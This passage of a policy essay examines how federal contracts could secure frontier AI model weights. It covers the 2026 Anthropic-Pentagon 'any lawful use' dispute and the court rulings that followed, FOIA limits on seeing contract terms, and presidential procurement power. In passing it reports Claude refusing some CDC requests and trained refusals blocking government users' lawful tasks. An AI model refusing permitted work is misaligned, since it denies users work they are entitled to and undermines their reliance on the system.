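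The bank also has less reason to ask. It will demand that its customers' records stay private and that the service keep running, but most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the thief runs with the model. So private demand would probably do much more to spread the parts of a federal standard that protect customers' data than the parts that protect the model.

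A trusted certificate might make up for the lack of visibility. Tomei, Jain and Franklin argue in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that insurance, audits and purchasing standards can push companies toward safer AI because buyers are uncertain about the risks and will pay to reduce them. They point to cyber insurance, where companies with weak defenses pay more or can't get cover. Insurers, however, set prices based on the claims they expect to pay. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is more likely to help with the operational risks of using AI than with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A certificate is also useful only if it is accurate, unlike MORSECORP's score of 104.

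How much a lab saves by selling every customer the same product depends on what the security term covers. A classified copy of a model is already separate from the commercial one, so a lab can protect the government's copy and leave everything else unchanged. But a lab usually has one research staff, and its main training clusters serve every customer. If the contract requires it to vet the people who can access the weights, or to limit how data leaves the cluster, it will have trouble doing this only for the government, so all its customers will benefit.

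The scope of the original clause matters more for security than it did for accessibility, because private buyers spread the accessibility standard by asking for it. The Pentagon would have to write the wider protection for model weights into its own agreements, and that protection would reach only the labs that sign them and perhaps the cloud companies they use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of government purchases, so they have an interest in showing that purchasing works. Yet they call such policies a starting point and concede that, however strong, they are unlikely to deal fully with the risks of frontier AI, because some developers don't sell to government agencies. They are unsure whether insurers, investors and business customers would fill the gap. They also single out China, which builds many frontier systems but has little independent assessment of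 them. American purchasing rules are unlikely to change that.

Of the groups that some hope might fill the gap, only investors have obvious leverage over a lab like Safe Superintelligence. They have an interest in its security because a rival that stole its research could make their shares worthless. They have much less reason to pay to protect everyone else from what a thief might do with the model.

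## What happens when a lab refuses the government's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal business. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, not how well Anthropic protected it. Even so, it is the best evidence so far on whether a lab can refuse the government's terms without being penalized.

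### The term Anthropic would not accept

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and the government had approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives this history, most of which neither side disputes.

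The usage policy for the military's version of Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with the model and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage autonomous war, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

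On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth turned the Pentagon's request into a rule. His AI strategy memo, the one that declared "speed wins", told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Tillipman points out that the memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. That wording seems to cover refusals trained into a model as well as limits written in a contract. (The General Services Administration has since drafted a similar clause for civilian agencies.)

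Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was threatening both to ban Claude as a danger to the military and to force Anthropic to supply it because the military needed it.

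Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

### The ban and the deal with OpenAI

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump used Truth Social to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering customers' emails.

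Agencies began to comply the same day. The personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury had removed the company's models by the end of the following week.

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and left the disputed subjects to existing laws and Pentagon policies, as the Pentagon interprets them. Amendments that Sam Altman announced on March 2 barred the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans inside the United States. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use it. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could undo the promise, because officials could describe information about Americans as an incidental result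 of some other task.

OpenAI's stronger protection is technical. By its own account, it keeps control of access and monitoring and can check whether anyone crosses its limits. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, which rested largely on the fear that a supplier could interfere with a model in use. OpenAI got its deal while claiming more technical control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude.

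Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, after the announcement, under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

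### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also claimed that Anthropic had asked for a say in operational decisions, and complained that it had used the press to pressure the Pentagon.

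Some of this rested on real events. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Based on media reports in the court record, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

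The government's worry is reasonable, because commanders who rely on a model need to know that it will do what they ask, and the company that trains each new version largely decides what that version will refuse. Joel Thayer, who supported the government in court, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a product the military depends on while keeping control over the product's lawful uses.

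The evidence about Anthropic was much weaker than the general argument. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. The "approval role" was Anthropic's suggestion that officials could call to ask for an exception to its limits. The disease control agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining case was based on a lack of trust.

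The government didn't seem very afraid either. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, its new model, and held talks with the White House about working together on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the model.

### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the 2018 act. It challenged the Section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in the federal district court in Northern California.

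| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California district court | Blocks the posts and the Section 3252 designation while the case continues |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Leaves the designation under the 2018 act in force while the case continues |
| August 27 | California district court | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one | Upholds the designation under the 2018 act |

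In April the D.C. Circuit weighed the harm to each side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the court describing Anthropic's side as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

The final rulings differ partly because the two laws differ. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Lin held that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk as Section 3252 defines it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*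 (2026), held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive because its definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could probably designate any of them. The 2018 act requires the Secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", which should narrow the power. But Bot Mutiny reports that the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" so he could avoid the delay of examining each use of Claude separately.

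Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts by hostile people. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

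Kevin Frazier reaches a similar view from the legislative history in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turned a defense against foreign spies into a way of coercing suppliers.

The courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and the wording of the two laws doesn't explain why. Lin found that it had. Hegseth's post attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and he and Trump announced the penalty before anyone had made the findings the law requires. Katsas disagreed because of the timing. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he notes that Anthropic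 had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon gave it work and sought more, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term.

If Lin is right about what happened, a lab that quietly refuses a security clause is fairly safe. The D.C. Circuit's account is more worrying for labs considering a refusal, because if Katsas is right, the refusal alone was enough to prompt the government's response.

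On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority for his wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic.

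### Could Anthropic walk away?

Anthropic was, in one sense, free to refuse the Pentagon's term, since no law required it to accept. Lin noted that the Pentagon was equally free to buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

Anthropic wanted to keep the work on its existing terms. The government could have just canceled the contract, but Hegseth tried to make other companies drop Anthropic too. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent.

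Anthropic's sales still grew enormously, and the March injunction blocked the broadest measures within a month. But Anthropic is one of the richest startups in the world and could afford to sue in two courts at once. A small lab that lost most of its customers in the first few weeks might have had to give in before any judge ruled. Even the narrower designation discourages customers. In October, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

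Because of the dispute, the Pentagon also left Anthropic out of the May 2026 agreements for classified networks. Altman had predicted that the government would always find at least one lab, probably xAI, willing to do whatever it wanted. In a dispute over security, competition among labs would help the government only if every lab faced the same clause. If officials negotiate separately with each lab, the one offering the weakest security at the lowest price may win.

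The government has other ways to put pressure on a lab. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies, so a lab could apparently lose its federal work without breaking any term it had signed. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which need no contract, against Anthropic's most advanced models.

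Together these measures make a lab's consent to contract terms less free than it looks. They may also discourage labs from signing. CCIA warns that the D.C. Circuit ruling creates new uncertainty for commercial technology firms that want national security work.

### The lab's security duties end too

After the designation, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic. Any security duties in those contracts would normally have ended with them. A few duties, such as confidentiality, often continue after a contract ends, but only if the parties agree to that in advance.

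Anthropic's models were just as attractive to thieves after the contracts ended. The company announced Mythos in April and learned that month that contractors at data-labeling firms had been misusing their access to the model. Even if its Pentagon agreement had included the reporting clause in Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, the duty to report would have ended when the Pentagon canceled the agreement. Anthropic would then have had to report the misuse only if some other agreement required it.

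The Pentagon could ask a lab to keep its security promises for a year or two after a contract ends, which would be especially worthwhile if the lab's older models were still running on military networks. But the Pentagon would have no payments left to withhold, and a company that isn't asking for federal money is hard to sue under the False Claims Act. The government could still sue for breach of contract, though the damage from stolen weights would be difficult to estimate in dollars.

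In this case the government itself ended the arrangement, over a subject unrelated to security. Officials who want to protect model weights cannot control when a colleague starts a dispute over surveillance or a president takes offense. NSPM-11 creates more ways for an arrangement to end like this.

To its credit, Anthropic continued to cooperate voluntarily. It gave government partners access to Mythos and worked on securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. This shows that a lab can keep talking to the government without a contract. But voluntary cooperation can still leave officials dependent on the company choosing to tell them about a theft, and contract terms were supposed to reduce that dependence.

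### When the military cannot stop using the model

Hegseth's threat took a long time to carry out. He allowed up to six months for the transition away from Claude, and the military reportedly kept using it in the war with Iran while he was calling Anthropic a danger to national security. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become very dependent on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

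The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved elsewhere. A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest should follow by October.

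Ending the contract is a poor answer to an urgent security failure. If the NSA found foreign hackers inside a lab's training cluster, the Pentagon would want the lab to act that day. But if the military needed the lab's model for another six months, the lab would know that officials couldn't end the contract right away. Officials would do better with smaller penalties they can apply at once, such as withholding a payment or refusing to install the next version until the lab fixes the problem.

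On the other hand, the Pentagon did eventually replace a model it depended on during a war, and other labs will have noticed. The next switch should also be quicker, because the May agreements give the Pentagon several suppliers on its classified networks.

### Would a lab refuse a security clause?

Anthropic's record suggests that security terms are easier to accept than terms on use. The company went through the long vetting for its clearance and met the government's cloud security requirements, but later risked billions of dollars in a dispute over two sentences in a usage policy.

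A lab has good reasons to treat security requirements differently from terms on how its models are used. Its weights are its most valuable property, and it loses money if a rival copies them. Guarding them also doesn't require its staff to help with anything they consider wrong. A clause that applied to every lab selling to the Pentagon would partly answer Anthropic's objection to tightening security on its own, though developers that don't sell to the government would still be free to do less.

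A lab that objected to restricting who can copy its weights also could not expect the kind of support Anthropic received. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, retired military officers and 149 former judges filed briefs on its side, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store.

But the security terms Anthropic accepted mostly concerned the government's information and the systems that handle it. The harder demands would cover the lab's research staff, its unreleased models and the clusters where it trains them. They would slow the lab's work, and some would let government inspectors into its most secret projects. A lab would probably accept such terms in principle and then ask for a narrower scope, a later deadline and the right to assess itself, rather than refuse them publicly. Defense contractors obtained much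 of this from CMMC. If a lab did the same, no court case would make the concessions public.

If a lab refused outright, the Pentagon might have a better legal case for a supply chain risk designation than it had against Anthropic. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, and a lab's weak defenses make it easier for a foreign hacker to tamper with a model before the Pentagon receives it. This might satisfy even Henderson's reading, because the hacker would have the hostile intent she thought the law required. Theft fits the act less well, since copying the weights doesn't change how the Pentagon's version works. The Secretary would also have to explain why obvious milder measures, such as an inspection or a deadline for repairs, would not be enough.

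Even a lawful designation would protect only the Pentagon, whose networks would no longer run a model that someone might have tampered with. The lab would still have weak security but no longer have a contract requiring it to improve, and foreign hackers could still steal its weights.

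## Can the public see the terms?

The Pentagon has not published its agreements with the frontier labs. Outsiders know about them only from a lawsuit, the companies' own statements and a few lines in federal spending databases. None of these sources shows whether a lab has promised to guard its model weights.

### What the spending databases show

Anyone can look up OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon on HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award data. The entry, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, lists the dates, the office that made the award and a short description of the work, but not the terms. The Pentagon announced a value of $200 million, but the entry lists a maximum of $1,999,999, which is roughly what the Pentagon committed at signing.

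Other deals are easy to miss. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million Cyber Command contract for "AI platform training", about 75 percent more than the Pentagon had put into the better-known $200 million agreement. Poulson partly blames the disclosure rules. OT agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the public site for federal spending, and the procurement database that does list them now redirects to a site that requires a login. The data isn't entirely reliable either, since a security researcher inserted two fake $1 subcontracts for OpenAI.

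### What the lawsuit produced

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. If an exemption covers only part of a document, the agency must release any other part it can reasonably separate. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) cites this rule.

The Intercept requested the labs' Pentagon contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued for them with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal advocacy group. In September 2026 it described more than 400 pages the government had released, many heavily redacted. They cover the four labs' 2025 agreements and some later amendments. More than half of the agreements' two-year term had passed before the public could see this much of them.

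Based on the documents, OpenAI's classified-network deal appears to be an amendment to the 2025 agreement, which was an OT. OpenAI left this question open when it announced the deal in February.

All four agreements let the labs and the Pentagon share information with each other. The labs advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform. In return, the Pentagon may give them test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. A foreign spy inside one of these labs could therefore find military plans as well as model weights. The Pentagon wrote its older security clauses to protect the plans, not the weights.

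The labs' forecasts of the risks from coming models are supposed to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had emphasized risks that suited the companies. She would rather rely on independent assessors. But a lab knows more than anyone else about a model it is still training, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask. The forecasts are not public, so the public can't compare them with what happened later.

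The government blacked out its descriptions of work it later added to the agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, it also blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight", which may or may not describe the monitoring that OpenAI presents as its main safeguard. The documents from Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, which might include one.

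### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Even an unredacted passage can leave readers unsure what a lab agreed to. One document in the release, version "P00003" of OpenAI's agreement, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" that are designed for national security work and have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* recounts its reporters' attempts to find out whether this was the real contract.

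The requesters had good reason to think they had the signed agreement. They had asked only for final, signed documents, and no page was marked as a draft. A separate paper, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon then confirmed that the document was the signed agreement.

Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer. OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in an earlier draft, and that the company had rejected it and never agreed to such language. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

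OpenAI's account is plausible. Agencies do mix up drafts, and a flat denial would be risky if a court could later make the government release the signed text. But the February 6 signature is still unexplained, and the Pentagon's denial is narrower. Its spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract, which would also be true if the two sides had signed a contract containing it and later replaced that contract. The February 27 amendment has the same heading on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

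A security clause could cause the same problem. If a released document gave a lab 72 hours to report stolen weights and the lab said the signed version gave it a month, the public couldn't tell which deadline applied. The Pentagon's lawyer also gave two answers on the same day about which text was in force. Different staff handle records requests and contracts, but an agency that struggles to find its signed agreement may also struggle to enforce it.

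### Why the rest stays hidden

FOIA exempts properly classified records, which covers some of what the labs do on classified networks. It also exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, and a lab could claim that exemption for details of its security. Officials who improperly release such material can be fined, imprisoned and dismissed under the Trade Secrets Act, so they have a personal reason to be careful with it.

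FOIA also exempts information whose disclosure another statute forbids or limits, and the Department of Defense lists such statutes in *DoD Exemption 3 Statutes* (2017). Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Research projects*, the Pentagon can withhold for five years the proposals, confidential business plans and confidential technical information that companies submit when seeking an OT. If a lab described its defenses in a 2025 proposal, the description could stay secret until 2030, when it would be mostly out of date.

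A different statute covers proposals in competitions for ordinary contracts. According to PolicyRisk's *Prohibition on Release of Contractor Proposals*, agencies may not release these proposals under FOIA unless the contract includes them. Putting a security plan in the contract makes the plan enforceable but also removes this protection. Other exemptions might still apply, but a lab worried about disclosure has one more reason to keep its plan out of the contract.

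No general rule requires agencies to publish the contract terms they negotiate. In 2008, Senators Barack Obama, John McCain and Tom Coburn proposed a bill to put all contract documents online, but it failed, according to Government Executive's *Publishing contracts online* (2011). In 2010, when Obama was president, the Pentagon and two other agencies asked the public how they might post contracts, but they dropped the idea the following February.

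The Federal Register notice *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Enhancing Contract Transparency* (2011) gives the agencies' reasons. One commenter had warned that the government would have to redact more than 30 million transactions a year. The agencies also thought that most contract text was either standard clauses that were already public or sensitive material that people could request under FOIA.

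When an agency buys AI as ordinary commercial software, outsiders can guess at the terms by reading the company's standard agreement. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) calls this the most common route. Outsiders have no comparable document to read when the agency uses an other transaction (OT) agreement instead.

Companies disclose some terms in their own statements, but they choose what to quote. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes two paragraphs of the February deal and two clauses from the amendment that followed. All four are about how the Pentagon may use the models, and none covers how OpenAI must protect them.

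Some of OpenAI's claims also go beyond the contract text it has quoted. It says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so later changes won't loosen the limits, but in the quoted text only the weapons directive has a date that would fix the version. The new language it quotes also omits the Pentagon's assurance about the NSA and other intelligence agencies. Both terms could appear elsewhere in the agreement.

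Asking officials directly has not helped much. In 2025 DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office how it had vetted the four labs' models before making the awards, and did not get a full answer.

Public disputes have been more informative. People learned about the "any lawful use" term largely because Anthropic refused it openly and then went to court. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling against the company could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, so the public may learn less this way in the future.

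### Who sees more than the public?

Congressional committees can ask the Pentagon for the agreements, including classified ones, but they automatically receive much less. A 2021 law requires an annual report to the defense committees on the use and funding of OTs. It also calls for a public database of individual agreements, though the Secretary can leave an agreement out on national security grounds. The data he must collect includes the participants, dates and amounts, but not the terms. An earlier law required more detailed yearly reports on prototype agreements, but only through 2023.

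GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general can read the department's files and publish their findings in general terms. That is how the public learned in 2019 that defense contractors were using weak passwords. But audits take a long time, and auditors may need the agreement to give them a right of access before they can look inside a lab.

A company that loses an ordinary contract can ask the agency to explain why. If it files a formal protest, its outside lawyers can usually read the winner's file, but they aren't allowed to show it to their client. Rivals can learn much less about OTs, because GAO generally doesn't review how the Pentagon awards them.

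Labs in a government program can also see more of its terms than labs outside it. The White House shows its framework for testing frontier models only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' concern that this gives some companies a head start. An unpublished security standard would do the same. If the Pentagon worked out its rules for protecting model weights with four labs, a fifth would have to guess what to build before it could bid.

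### Which parts of a security standard should be public?

Publishing a full description of a lab's defenses would help a thief. If a public contract listed the engineers who can reach the weights, or gave the lab until March to require a second approval for access, a foreign intelligence service would know whom to recruit and how long it had before the rule took effect. Congress has accepted this reasoning for nuclear material. One statute on the Pentagon's FOIA list protects security plans for that material from disclosure even when they are unclassified.

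A security requirement is less sensitive than a description of how one lab meets it. The 110 security requirements for defense contractors have been public for years. Auditors found that some companies had not followed them, and keeping the list secret would not have improved those companies' security.

Tillipman makes a similar distinction about government tests of frontier models. She accepts that officials should hide the test questions, attack methods and detailed scoring, because developers would otherwise game the test. But she thinks the standard, the decision about each model and the way to challenge that decision should be public, with classified details of the threat in a separate annex. Her distinction also works well for security contracts. The public text could require two people to approve any access to model weights, while the annex explained how particular foreign hackers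 have got around such controls.

Some people who are usually wary of AI regulation agree with her. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The Cato Institute (2026) wants specific restrictions on dangerous details, and public definitions and criteria. Agencies routinely publish drafts of rules that are still changing, which weakens another argument for the secrecy, that the framework isn't final.

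A company that the government rules against needs more than a published standard. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that the company should get written reasons, a way to have a restriction lifted and an appeal to a different authority, with narrow redactions for national security. Under a security contract, these protections would let a lab dispute a failed inspection without leaking it to the press.

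Deciding whether to publish the result of an inspection is harder. Announcing that a lab has failed shows attackers where to look, while hiding the failure leaves customers uninformed and reduces the pressure on the lab to improve. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the company time to fix it before they publish. The Pentagon could do the same with lab inspections and publish a simple pass or fail after 90 days. That would work for a missing approval step, but not for a general inability to keep out state hackers, which could take years to fix.

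The agencies that gave up on posting contracts in 2011 still described a workable method. One commenter suggested that the winning company post a redacted copy of its contract and receive no payment on its first invoice until it did. Contracts below a threshold, such as $10 million, would be exempt. The agencies said any future rule should include at least these features and a government check of the redactions. Checking redactions across all federal purchasing would be a huge job, but a few lawyers could do it for the frontier labs. The threshold would need care, because OpenAI's agreement would be exempt if officials used the $1,999,999 listed in the database.

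## Can a president impose contract rules without Congress?

A president can impose some contract rules without new legislation, but courts disagree about how far this power extends. It comes mainly from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the president set purchasing policy for the whole government. The leading cases under the act concern wages, strikes and vaccines, so it is somewhat uncertain how they would apply to an AI lab.

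### What the 1949 act says

Before 1949 no single agency organized federal purchasing. Congress asked a commission led by former president Herbert Hoover to study the problem, and the commission found "shocking instances of wasteful practices", according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022). Congress responded by creating the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, and putting the president in charge of purchasing policy.

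The act's stated purpose is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying things. A separate provision lets the president issue policies he considers necessary "to carry out this subtitle", meaning the act's own purchasing rules, as long as the policies are consistent with the act. Most of the legal argument is about whether he can issue policies only to carry out those rules or also to pursue the act's purpose.

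For decades the question rarely came up. The Sixth Circuit's *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023) recounts that Truman used the 1949 act to set up a council on fire safety, and that Eisenhower used it to organize motor pools and order new flags when Hawaii became a state. Presidents in those years also banned race discrimination by federal contractors, but without citing the act. Jimmy Carter was the first to rely on it expressly to set rules for contractors.

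### Wage limits for contractors

In November 1978 Carter announced voluntary limits on pay and price increases across the economy. Pay was to rise by no more than 7 percent a year, and each company was to raise its prices a little more slowly than before. Companies with federal contracts worth more than $5 million had to certify that they complied. A company that broke the limits could lose its contract and its eligibility for future ones, although officials could waive the penalty if the product was essential to national security and nobody else could supply it.

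Labor unions sued, and a trial judge blocked the program. The full federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling, six to three, in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright held that "economy" and "efficiency" cover more than the lowest price, and that the order was lawful because it had a "sufficiently close nexus" with them. He reasoned that the government negotiates many of its purchases, especially military ones, so it would pay less if its suppliers held down wages and prices. If the limits slowed inflation generally, it would pay less for everything.

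The second half of that reasoning could justify a great deal, since almost anything that helps the economy eventually lowers the government's bills. Wright said the decision was not "a blank check", but he didn't explain where the limit was.

The unions also argued that the program was a mandatory wage control, which Congress had ruled out. Wright answered that nobody has a right to a government contract, and that companies that want one "must meet the Government's terms; others need not." British ministers could have defended their blacklist the same way, though that would have done little to help a firm like W. T. Parker.

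### Replacing workers on strike

In March 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from signing contracts worth more than $100,000 with employers that permanently replaced workers during a lawful strike. A 1993 Senate bill to restrict the practice had failed to pass. Clinton argued in the order that permanent replacements made strikes longer and deprived employers of experienced workers' skills, making those employers less reliable suppliers. Federal contractors and subcontractors employed about 26 million people, 22 percent of the labor force.

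Business groups sued and won in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), where the D.C. Circuit held that the order conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions and strikes. The government had argued that it was only choosing its suppliers, as any customer may. But federal labor law can override a contract condition when the government is really regulating, as the D.C. Circuit (2003) explained in a case about notices that contractors had to post for their workers. The government conceded in *Reich* that a president could not use the 1949 act to override a prohibition in another statute.

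The failed bill doesn't seem to have decided the case. When the D.C. Circuit (1996) declined to rehear it, one judge wrote separately that the holding rested "squarely" on the conflict with labor law. So Congress's failure to pass a general security law for AI labs probably wouldn't stop a president from ordering security terms in contracts. Federal law also gives labs no right to leave their model weights poorly protected. Staff vetting terms are more likely to cause a legal problem, because a clause that excluded researchers by national origin would conflict with civil rights laws.

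*Reich* also settled whether companies can challenge such an order in court. The government argued that nobody could, because the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The court heard the case anyway, because the Labor Secretary had to carry out the order. A lab willing to sue the government, its customer, could challenge a presidential order on AI security the same way.

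### The vaccine mandate

On September 9, 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to put a new clause in their contracts requiring contractors to follow guidance from a federal task force. The task force then told contractors to have their employees vaccinated against Covid-19. The rule covered people who worked on a federal contract or "in connection with" one, and anyone who shared a workplace with them. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers. The White House budget office found that vaccination would reduce absences and so make contractors' work cheaper.

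Three appeals courts upheld orders blocking the vaccine mandate for federal contractors while lawsuits continued: the Eleventh Circuit in August 2022, the Fifth that December and the Sixth in January 2023. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that Congress could make vaccination a condition of contracts, but found that it probably hadn't. None of the three courts said that the government could never require its suppliers to be vaccinated.

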